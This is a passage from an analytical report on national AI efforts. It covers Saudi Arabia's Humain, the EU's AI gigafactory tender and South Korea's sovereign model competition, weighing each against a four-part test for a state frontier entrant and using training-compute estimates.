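Humain ordered a bigger Arabic model from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax delivered humain-m3, which has 428 billion weights, more than 12 times as many as ALLaM 34B. HUMAIN (2026) describes it as a version of MiniMax's M3 that MiniMax trained further on more than a trillion tokens of native Arabic, about four times what the Saudi agency had in 2024. It had the highest average score among the models Humain compared on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Humain planned to release the weights in October under MiniMax's licence.

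This arrangement does not give Saudi Arabia a developer that it directs. Humain chose the language and paid, but MiniMax supplied the base model and did the training. The further training was also small by frontier standards. Even if all 428 billion weights had been active for every token, training on a trillion tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than V3's training took. The true figure must be much lower, because humain-m3, like V3, has a mixture-of-experts design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

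An agreement with the French company Mistral could lead to more Saudi involvement. The two companies plan to develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice models and later moving to frontier models that are strong in Arabic. Mistral values the collaboration at hundreds of millions of euros and says it will "explore" using Humain's data centres. For now, Humain has the money and the market while Mistral has the experience, but if Humain's researchers end up training these models alongside Mistral's, the work could meet the first condition.

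The Chinese connection could be awkward for Humain, which needs American export licences for its chips. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents it as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partners. Working with both countries is an advantage for an adopter, which can take the best model from either.

*HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that Amin promised in November that Humain would host an open-weight model with 3 trillion weights in Saudi Arabia in December. Hosting a model of this size needs little hardware. At one byte per weight, it would occupy 3 terabytes, which fits into the memory of two eight-chip B300 servers. Amin also said that Humain "owns the entire stack", but the company buys its chips from American companies and its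 largest Arabic model from a Chinese developer.

### The stake in xAI

Humain's biggest known investment in a frontier lab is the $3 billion it put into xAI shortly before the lab merged with SpaceX. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" and that its holding has since become SpaceX shares. Those shares amount to about 0.24% of the merged company, according to haqqin.az's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*.

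A shareholder with 0.24% cannot decide what xAI trains, so the stake fails the test's first condition. At Epoch AI's rates, the $3 billion would have paid for about 79 megawatts of Humain's own data centres, chips included, nearly as much as the whole Nvidia plan. A government set on training its own frontier model would probably have spent the money that way. Humain may have had other reasons to invest, since xAI is also a prospective tenant and owning shares in it may make the lease easier to close.

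### Does ALLaM make Saudi Arabia an entrant?

The case for calling Saudi Arabia an entrant depends on ALLaM, the only one of these activities in which a Saudi institution has clearly trained a model. ALLaM meets the first condition. The kingdom also has a team that has pretrained a model from random weights, which many countries lack, and Humain now has newer chips than that team used. One could reasonably argue that entry begins with small models, since DeepSeek tested the main parts of V3's design in an earlier model.

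Unlike Humain, DeepSeek followed each model with a larger one. The largest ALLaM in the 2024 paper had 70 billion weights, borrowed from Meta, and the version behind Humain Chat has 34 billion. Humain has focused on getting ALLaM into ministries and Microsoft's products, and it turned to MiniMax for a larger model. This is sensible for a company that wants Arabic speakers to use its services, but it does not meet the third condition, which is aiming to match the leaders.

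ALLaM does not meet the fourth condition either, since Humain has not announced a larger training run or an earlier deadline in reply to a new model from OpenAI or DeepSeek. The evidence of a regional contest over Arabic is better. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a review of national projects, reports that the Saudi agency intended to keep training on current open models as well as create new architectures, and the UAE has followed a similar course with Jais. But humain-m3 and Jais 3 appeared only about a month apart, too close for either to have prompted the other.

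Half of the first 100 megawatts at Neom still has no announced tenant. If Humain obtained those 50 megawatts, filled them with about 15,000 Rubin chips and reserved them for ALLaM, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, on the same generous assumption about Rubin's speed. The run could start in 2028 at the earliest, if the chips arrived as the campus opened. Grok 4 would be more than two years old by then.

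## Buying computing time for domestic users: the EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union has no company like G42 or Humain. Its main programme for AI computing would pay private consortia for time on large data centres, called "AI gigafactories", that the consortia finance, build and run. It would pass that time on to European researchers, public authorities and businesses. This would make the EU a buyer, one of the five roles a state can take. However, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first described the gigafactories as places to train the world's most advanced models, and it still lists frontier training among their uses.

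### From four sites to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactory plan at a summit in Paris in February 2025, with four sites and a €20 billion fund. *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) recounts her speech, in which she denied that Europe was late to the AI race and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs". By April the Commission had raised the number of sites to five. Each was to have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents for training and running frontier models, and the fund was to cover about a third of the investment.

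ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals, and OpenAI said it had offered to join some of the consortia. *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* (Orru, 2025) reports that the Commission had planned to open the formal competition in December 2025. That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, postponed it to January or February because officials were still working on the legal framework. The tender opened on 30 July 2026.

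By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites, four of them smaller than the original design. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that public funding has halved, from the €20 billion the Commission first wanted to invest to €10 billion from EU and national budgets combined. Average public support per site has fallen from €4 billion or €5 billion to about €1.4 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add at least €20 billion. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the total with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026 alone. OpenAI's computing budget for this year is larger than the whole European programme, which will be spent over several years.

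### JUPITER and the AI Factories

The gigafactories build on an older public network. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, has installed 12 machines and now oversees 19 "AI Factories". These are mostly public supercomputers with added AI chips, each with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents. They give start-ups, smaller companies and researchers access to computing and free technical help.

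The most powerful AI Factory is JUPITER, in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. EU law requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best AI Factory. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the seven new sites would more than double the computing power of the existing network.

### What the consortia must build

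The rules are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies compete in two categories, or lots, and each winner builds in two phases:

| | Medium site (lot 1) | Large site (lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
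| Minimum chips in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU payment for phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payment for phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match each EU payment. The EU's €1 billion for phase 1 is firm, but the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states have not yet agreed.

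The chip minimums require fewer physical chips than the figures suggest, because EuroHPC JU uses its own formula to convert each type of chip into H100-equivalents. For every number format, a chip's score is P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C), where C is the number of operations it can sustain each second and M is the number its memory can supply with data. The final score is a weighted average over formats from 32-bit down to 4-bit. The 4-bit formats carry 22.5% of the weight. The H100 scores zero on them because it has no 4-bit mode, so every newer chip that has one gains an advantage over it.

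By this formula, a GB300 in a 72-chip server counts as 4.55 H100s, compared with about 2.5 in Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE. A consortium could meet the 40,000 minimum with about 8,800 GB300s. By Epoch AI's measure, those equal about 22,000 H100s, slightly fewer than JUPITER has.

The power minimum suggests that the finished sites will be bigger than that. At Heim's rate of 500 B200s per megawatt, 150 megawatts would run 75,000 of them, which EuroHPC JU's formula counts as 240,000 H100s. A bidder may propose less power if it can justify the figure. Bidders for the large lot also earn extra marks for each additional chip up to 200,000, although scale is worth at most an eighth of the final score. The minimums for all seven sites add up to 930 megawatts, less than the Amazon-built site at New Carlisle has today.

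### Paying for time instead of buildings

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation behind the programme let public authorities support a site either by paying part of the construction cost or by promising to buy computing time of the same value, and the tender uses the second method. The consortium has to raise all the capital. The site must open and pass a technical audit within 18 months of signing, after which the authorities pay in instalments for five years.

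This is the anchor-customer arrangement that Humain uses with Nebius, except that the customer is the public, which loses little if the site never opens. However, a promise of income does not help with the up-front cost unless banks are also confident in the other customers.

The EU's payments are also capped at 17% of what the consortium spends on IT equipment, or 34% once a government has matched them. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays complaints from bidders, describes the money as covering only the AI chips. Under the tender, IT equipment also includes storage, networks, racks, cooling for the machines and system software. It excludes buildings, electricity and staff, so the public share of the full cost will still be well below 34%.

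The ceiling matters most for the large sites. A consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU over both phases, but EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory costs €4 billion to €5 billion or more. At Epoch AI's rates, servers and networks for 150 megawatts would cost roughly €3.4 billion, of which the EU would pay about €580 million. Public authorities will therefore probably spend less than the advertised €10 billion, unless the consortia build far beyond the minimum.

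### How much computing the public would get

If the EU and a host government each paid the full €200 million for the first phase of a large site, and an hour on one H100-equivalent cost €2, their €400 million would buy 200 million chip-hours. That is enough to run about 4,600 chips continuously for five years, or about a ninth of a 40,000-chip site.

This is a lot of computing time for most research. It is about 70 times the 2.8 million hours of DeepSeek-V3's final run, so a public institute could repeat that run every 25 days for five years. But a frontier run the size of Grok 4's would take about 420 million hours at V3's efficiency, more than twice the entire five-year purchase. The €2 billion of public money for the first phase of all seven sites would buy the continuous use of about 23,000 chips, roughly as many as JUPITER has.

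A ninth is also a fair estimate on more realistic assumptions. To earn the full payment under the 17% ceiling, the first phase would need about €1.2 billion of equipment, or some 50 megawatts, enough for 25,000 B200s. At the €2.00 to €3.50 per chip-hour that EuroHPC JU uses in its worked examples, €400 million would buy between 10% and 18% of such a site's computing time. Real bids could fall outside that range.

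In the first contract with a large site, 60% of this computing time goes to development platforms, where users train or adapt their own models, and 40% to ready-made services built on models that the site already hosts. For medium sites the split is half and half, and the buyers may change the proportions later. The hosted models can be open-source or commercial, and are mainly for public administrations and smaller companies without AI specialists. The tests that EuroHPC JU suggests for measuring a site's speed include ones that use Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1. A good part of the public's share may therefore go to running open-weight models from the United States and China.

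The tender also gives public buyers no firm right to many chips at once. If they ask for a single undivided block of computing, for example to train a large foundation model, the consortium need only provide it "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", so it could decline without breaking its contract. A public institute that used the 200 million hours in one go would occupy all 40,000 chips for nearly seven months. The operator would have to move every other customer off the site, and the institute would have no hours left for the remaining four years or more.

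### European control and its exemption

The sovereignty rules require a gigafactory to be in an EU country and the lead member of its consortium to be controlled by EU companies and citizens. The test of control covers voting rights, board seats and financial ties as well as majority ownership. The operator's own staff must carry out critical work inside the EU, and the site's operating records must stay there. A public governance body must approve any substantial change of ownership and any access for foreign customers that pose security concerns.

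Foreign companies can still join a consortium as minority partners. The list of eligible countries includes the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Saudi Arabia. The chips will also come from abroad because, as Virkkunen has acknowledged, the EU cannot yet design or make them. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply. Bidders need a plan for European cloud and AI software that will be in use by the fourth year, but EuroHPC JU only encourages them to add European chips during phase 2.

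The sovereignty conditions have a large exemption. A site's anchor customers may run their rented share of the machines in their own way, and the conditions need not apply to the services they sell from it. The tender expressly allows these customers to be American hyperscalers. The operator must still screen end users across the whole site and prevent leaks between tenants. But an American cloud company could serve European clients from a gigafactory while American authorities kept the power to demand those clients' data from the company.

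Open Future thinks this is likely to happen on a large scale. It cites a Commission assessment in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for around 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028. Bidders have to show letters of intent or contracts from customers, and signing customers of that size is the easiest way to reassure a bank. The tender requires bidders to explain how they will later widen their customer base to European users, but it is doubtful that anyone could enforce such a plan against a hyperscaler with a long lease.

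In the extreme case, a gigafactory would look rather like Abu Dhabi's campus. A foreign company would use most of the chips, and the domestic public would get perhaps a ninth, less than the fifth that G42 gets. The difference is that European companies would operate the core systems as well as control the building.

### Pledges, refusals and deadlines

A site can win only if its host government firmly commits funding. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion in total, according to a Politico story cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each offered €100 million for a smaller site. Portugal, Spain, Germany, Italy and Greece plan to provide €200 million for a larger one, according to the same story.

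The total is three times the €1 billion that governments must provide for phase 1, but less than the €5 billion needed to match the EU's maximum across both phases. It is also unevenly spread. Five governments want a large site and only three are available, so at least two will have to share or go without.

Nine governments, including Romania and the Netherlands, pledged nothing. The Dutch cabinet wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment and that it preferred to develop AI infrastructure flexibly, without reserving a large amount of computing in advance. That is reasonable for a government that expects prices to fall. Some other countries had already paid for AI Factories and wanted to concentrate on those.

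The deadline for bids, originally 12 November, has moved repeatedly. On 22 October, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-site lot to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and kept 3 December for the large-site lot. For technical reasons, it also told everyone who had started a bid to begin again through a new link.

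In late November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the deadline for the large lot had also moved, to 30 December, to give bidders more time. EuroHPC JU's notice of 5 November gives the earlier date, so the press report is the only source for the new one. If the report is right, both lots are still open.

The absence of bids in October is weak evidence of failure, because consortia often submit such documents in the last few days. Companies in several countries are interested. Spain's group consists of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026) describes a Nordic and Baltic consortium with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, and another, AION, that includes the French operators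 Orange and Iliad. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, the likely Czech bidder, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

The Commission still hopes to choose winners in early 2027 and see construction start that year, though TelecomTV puts the decision in the first half of the year. Winners would have 18 months after signing to open the first phase, so it could open as late as the end of 2028. The second phase would take up to another 12 months after its funding becomes available.

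### Who would fill the sites

The most serious criticism of the plan is that it neglects demand. Hess and Sieker, writing for the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank interface in October 2025, argue that the Commission treated a shortage of computing power as Europe's main problem. They count 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold about three times what V3 took. American developers made 28 of them, and Mistral made the only two European ones.

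Hess and Sieker argue that a company building such a site can't afford to leave billions of euros of chips idle, so it needs either one or two very large customers or a great many small ones. In the United States, the very large customers are the frontier labs, which either build for themselves, as xAI and Google do, or commit in advance to a cloud company's new site, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Europe has only one such lab, so Hess and Sieker think the gigafactories are highly unlikely to be able to rely on one or two very large customers.

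Hess and Sieker think the second approach is feasible but changes the purpose of the programme. Ordinary companies, universities and start-ups usually need between a few chips and a few dozen, for hours or days. Filling 90% of a 25,000-chip site would take more than 1,100 simultaneous customers using 20 chips each. Such a site would compete with the public AI Factories for users and with neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) on price, and would probably not be used to train frontier models. Hess and Sieker recommend that bidders name their customers and that the sites offer software and support that cheaper competitors lack.

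### Mistral's own data centres

Mistral could in principle be the exception, but it has been securing its own capacity. In 2025 it announced a campus at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, in partnership with the neocloud Fluidstack. Hess and Sieker list the project at 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and a gigawatt by 2028. The 2026 figure would be five times the minimum for a finished large gigafactory, and not far below the 600,000 required of all seven combined.

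Those are announced plans, and projects of this size often arrive late. By July 2026, McNeil reports, Mistral was already running one of the largest AI data centres in the EU at its Paris campus, though its models had not kept pace with those of OpenAI or DeepSeek. A lab that looks for chips as far away as Humain's sites might well rent part of a gigafactory at a good price, but it seems to have little reason to wait until the end of 2028 to make one its main training site.

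This also limits what the programme can do for European frontier work, because the company best able to use a very large cluster can already borrow money and build one faster than the EU can run a competition.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission defends the gigafactories mainly as a way to reduce dependence on American providers. Virkkunen calls access to large-scale computing power a "strategic necessity", and a Commission report to the European Parliament in June warned that European businesses and authorities would otherwise keep relying on these providers. This is a reason to want European data centres, but it does not show that they will attract customers. In September 2025 von der Leyen described the private sector's response as "overwhelming", but the 77 proposals came from groups that wanted to build sites, often with public support, while critics worry about a lack of customers.

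The gigafactory tender requires evidence of customers, makes the public sector an anchor customer, allows hyperscalers to take part, and pays for services aimed at small users as well as for raw computing. EuroHPC JU's announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), lists adaptation and inference alongside frontier training. In practice, the Commission has moved most of the way towards the many-customer model that Hess and Sieker proposed, though it keeps the language of the first model.

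According to Fakti, three participants in the bidding process told the news portal Reporter that the industry's early interest was giving way to scepticism because very few companies want to rent computing time to train their own models. Experts in the same account estimated that 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running finished models, and complained that the required half-and-half split does not match this demand. The requirement is looser than they suggest because it applies only to the time that public authorities buy, and the development platforms can run models as well as train them.

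If the 30/70 estimate is roughly right, the gigafactories could fill up with small customers' inference and never need a large lab, which would help them as businesses but hurt them as frontier projects. České Radiokomunikace says that Multiverse and the German company Polarise want to take tens of megawatts between them, which would be a sizeable part of a medium site. But Multiverse also belongs to Spain's consortium, and several bidders could count the same customer.

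Open Future makes the more basic objection that choosing very large sites also means choosing what kind of AI Europe should have. By building them before the demand exists, the EU pushes its companies towards products that need them. A supporter could reply that if the EU waits for demand, American companies will meet it first. Both arguments depend on how much European organisations will spend on AI in 2030, and nobody has a reliable forecast of that.

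### The gigafactories under the four-part test

The EU is not a state, but the test works if the EU and a host government count as one public authority. The programme fails the first condition because no public institution trains models under it. EuroHPC JU distributes computing time, and the users decide how to use it. The governance body can block a new owner or a foreign customer, but it cannot order anyone to train a model. A government that directed one of Europe's publicly funded model projects might meet the condition through that project, with a gigafactory supplying the computing time.

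The second condition, enough computing power in one place, is closer to being met. Every project must have at least one location that reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents by the end of phase 2, so even the dispersed Nordic and Baltic plan would need a substantial main site. By Epoch AI's method of counting, a finished large site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months with the minimum number of chips, or in about four months if it used all 150 megawatts. The public's tenth of the site could not do this without a guaranteed block.

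The EU could buy more computing time. Renting all 40,000 chips in a large site's first phase for five years, at €2 per chip per hour, would cost €3.5 billion, a little more than the member states have already pledged. That would be enough for about four training runs the size of Grok 4's. Timing would be a bigger obstacle than money, because if frontier training runs kept growing at their recent rate, those of mid-2028 would be more than 100 times as large as Grok 4's.

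The EU's declared aims give it a better claim than the UAE or Saudi Arabia to meet the third condition. Von der Leyen has talked openly about leadership, and Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said in October that Europe had lost the first part of the technological race but need not lose the second. A declaration is enough for this condition, so one could reasonably say that the EU meets it. Its conduct gives a different impression, because the judges award marks for price, sound finances, scale, energy efficiency and European control, and no criterion requires a model that matches the leaders.

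The programme fails the fourth condition, that plans speed up when rivals advance. Between February 2025 and December 2026, while the leading companies multiplied their computing budgets, the Commission halved the public money, opened the competition seven months late and then extended the deadlines. It added sites but made most of them smaller. Officials attributed the delays to unfinished legislation, national budget procedures and bidders' need for more time, none of which was related to what OpenAI or DeepSeek had just released.

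## National projects that train their own models

In October 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced a frontier project with about ten times the budget of the model competition it was already running. South Korea changed its plans because a rival had moved ahead, which the European Commission has not done. Several other governments also pay for training, but Korea is the strongest candidate for a new state entrant.

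### South Korea's competition

The ministry launched its competition in June 2025, asking for models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leaders. Fifteen consortia applied and the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe the format as a tournament. Every six months the ministry would compare the teams' models, drop the weakest team and give the others more resources, until two winners remained with support through 2027.

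The Korean government's support was modest. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) puts the total at 200 billion won, about $150 million, while Kan and colleagues put the budget for the whole competition at about $350 million. SK Telecom and Naver already had chips, so the ministry rented some from them for the other three teams. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the support on offer was either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 H100s. Over six months, 1,024 H100s provide about 4.5 million GPU-hours, which would cover DeepSeek-V3's final training run and leave 1.7 million hours for experiments. The teams could therefore try to repeat DeepSeek's work, but they didn't have enough compute to do the same with OpenAI's.

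The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. LG came first. The ministry removed NC AI for missing the benchmark threshold, and also removed Naver, although it had passed.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

Naver's entry could process pictures as well as text, using an image encoder, a separate neural network that turns a picture into numbers. In early January, critics compared the encoder's weights with those of one from Alibaba's Qwen models. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that they found high cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Networks trained from different random starting values normally have almost none, so a high score is strong evidence of copying.

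Naver had stated in its technical report that it used an outside encoder. The company argued that the encoder was replaceable, that it had one of its own, and that the borrowed part was a small share of the system. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) has a transcript of the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, explaining the decision. He said Naver had used the weights of its video and audio encoders "as-is", without updating them, whereas the developer of a sovereign model must initialise the weights and then train them itself. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* instead reported that Naver had fine-tuned overseas models. That is almost the opposite fault, since fine-tuning would have updated the weights, and the transcript is the better source.

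Kan and colleagues say that the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow, and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver did not appeal or reapply. In June it published its own image encoder, which NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) presents as a component for defence systems.

### What "from scratch" means

Teams may copy an architecture, the design that sets how many layers a model has and how information passes between them. Ryu said that the ministry encourages open source. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a later entry by the start-up Motif Technologies, credits DeepSeek for its method of compressing the model's working memory and Qwen for a gate that filters what each layer passes on. These designs came without trained weights, so Motif still had to do all the training.

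A tokenizer is a table of word fragments and also contains no weights. Ryu's answers did not cover tokenizers, but by his reasoning a borrowed one should pass. The numbers a model learns for each token are weights, so the same reasoning does not apply to them. Korean teams have a practical reason to make their own tokenizers anyway. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Upstage, finds that foreign models' tokenizers use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

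Encoders are harder to judge. Ryu's basic requirement was that training begin after the team initialises the weights, and a retrained Alibaba encoder would still start from Alibaba's weights, although he also stressed that Naver's encoders were frozen, which might suggest that further training would make one acceptable. The ministry said it would make the standard more specific, and The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry was considering different scores for different degrees of independent training.

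Upstage copied 5.7 billion of Solar Open 2's 250 billion weights from the model's predecessor, which it had also trained, and gave the rest random values. In a test on a slightly smaller model, starting this way took 58% as much text to reach the same training error as starting with all weights random. A rule that every weight must begin at random would disqualify Solar Open 2, even though no other company had trained any part of it.

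A model is therefore best described as trained from scratch if its developer started every weight, in every network the model needs, from random values and did all the training itself. Solar Open 2 meets this definition, but Naver's entry would not, even if Naver had trained the encoder further.

The definition allows training on text that another model wrote. In the main stage of Solar Open 2's pretraining, 60% of the text was synthetic. NVIDIA says the Korean project will use its open Nemotron datasets to develop and distil reasoning models. Nobody can take back what a model has learned from such text, but a team that relies on a stronger model's answers needs new ones for each model generation.

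Experts disagree about whether the rule is worth having. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University supports the ministry, arguing that models meant for critical national infrastructure should carry no risk of dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thinks the important thing is the right to modify and operate a model without anyone's permission. Naver had the encoder on its own computers, so Alibaba could not switch it off, though a licence dispute was possible. The rule makes more sense as a way to build skills. Ryu said that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a team that has trained every part of a model knows how to replace any of them.

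### The second round

Motif Technologies took the vacant place. Kan and colleagues report that the company had fewer than 30 people, had raised $17 million and had 768 B200s. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The model has 314 billion weights but uses 13.2 billion for each token. Motif trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's total.

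Motif 3 scored highest of the four entries on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, and LG's model was more than twice the size of Motif 3. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues write that Motif 3 was well ahead of the best American open models at the time.

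In August the ministry eliminated Motif despite its lead on the index. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, and Motif scored 2.4 points above the four-team average on it, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). Ryu said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. According to Kan and colleagues, the expert reviewers also worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, although the competition requires teams to publish their work. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reported that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, but only the other three teams went on to the third round.

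Matching the frontier was probably not the government's main aim, since it stopped supporting the team that had come closest to it at the lowest cost. The ministry did have reasons to prefer companies with millions of customers, and benchmark scores can mislead.

The remaining teams each have about 1,000 B200s, roughly the computing power DeepSeek used for V3. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take them about two decades. Their models are also well behind the best open models. IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* lists 2 December scores on a newer, harder version of the index: 66 for Claude Fable 5.2, 38 for Amazon's open-weight Ergo, 14 for Upstage's Solar Pro 4, 9 for SK Telecom's A.X K2 and 8 for LG's K-EXAONE. Motif 3 is not in this ranking, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

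LG has since improved its model. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that K-EXAONE 2.5 narrowly beat V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's lighter model, on three of four tests of agent skills. On a software engineering test, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 59 and GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, scored 64. These are LG's own measurements.

The government is also creating users for Korean models. On 15 December it will launch "AI for all", a set of free AI agents from consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). IT之家 reports that at least half of each service's use must run on the consortium's own Korean models and another 30% on models from other Korean companies. Operators may make limited use of foreign models, but without state money. The government has said that the services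 perform 90% as well as paid foreign ones, but critics want to see how it measured this.

### Korea's frontier project

The second programme is meant to begin in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The state would receive shares, perhaps in a new company that brings the leading Korean developers together, and private investors would have to match its money. The National Assembly is due to vote on the budget in December. The ministry could choose the developer as early as February, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

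Ryu told reporters that competition had entered a different phase since April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Companies in the existing programme had told the ministry that to compete at the frontier they would need to pool resources instead of dividing them. The ministry also lowered its expectations for that first programme. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials now concede the 95% target has become harder to reach, and that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to bring the programme's models closer to the open-weight ones in use worldwide. The third evaluation continues, but the choice of two finalists has been delayed from the end of 2026 to February.

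Korea clearly meets two of the four conditions for a state entrant. It has declared that it aims to match the leaders, and it responded with a far larger plan within six months of an American rival releasing a closed model. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, objected that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing in 2025 and that Korea lacked a strategy (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That is a fair criticism of the first plan, but a government that revises a weak plan because a rival has advanced is acting as a competitor.

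It is less certain that the state directs the work. In the competition, the ministry sets the rules and can withdraw support, but LG and SK Telecom decide what to train and could continue without that support. Korea would meet this condition too if the state's shares in the new company carried enough votes.

Korea does not yet have enough computing power in one place. Under the same generous assumption about Rubin's speed as for Humain, 10,000 Rubin chips would equal about 100,000 H100s. They could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months, or in three if private investors bought another 10,000. But Grok 4 will be 20 months old when the project starts, and if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would by then need about 15 times as much computing. Ryu's narrower goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models is more realistic.

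Korea could later buy more computing power domestically. Kan and colleagues describe a $919 billion plan by SK Group, GS Group and Naver to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, but expect the companies to sell much of that capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. The 10,000 Rubin chips would need only about 33 megawatts.

### The UAE's and Switzerland's models

Public institutions in the UAE and Switzerland have used more compute for a single model than Upstage or Motif did. The table gives estimates of the compute used in each model's main training run, based on the same rule of thumb as for V3.

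| Model | Released | Active weights per token | Training tokens | Computing, V3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.2 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1.9 |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 1.5 |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | July 2026 | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 0.3 |
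| Motif 3 (South Korea) | July 2026 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.3 |

The Korean models took the least computing to train because, like DeepSeek-V3, they use mixture-of-experts designs. Even Apertus took only about an eightieth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

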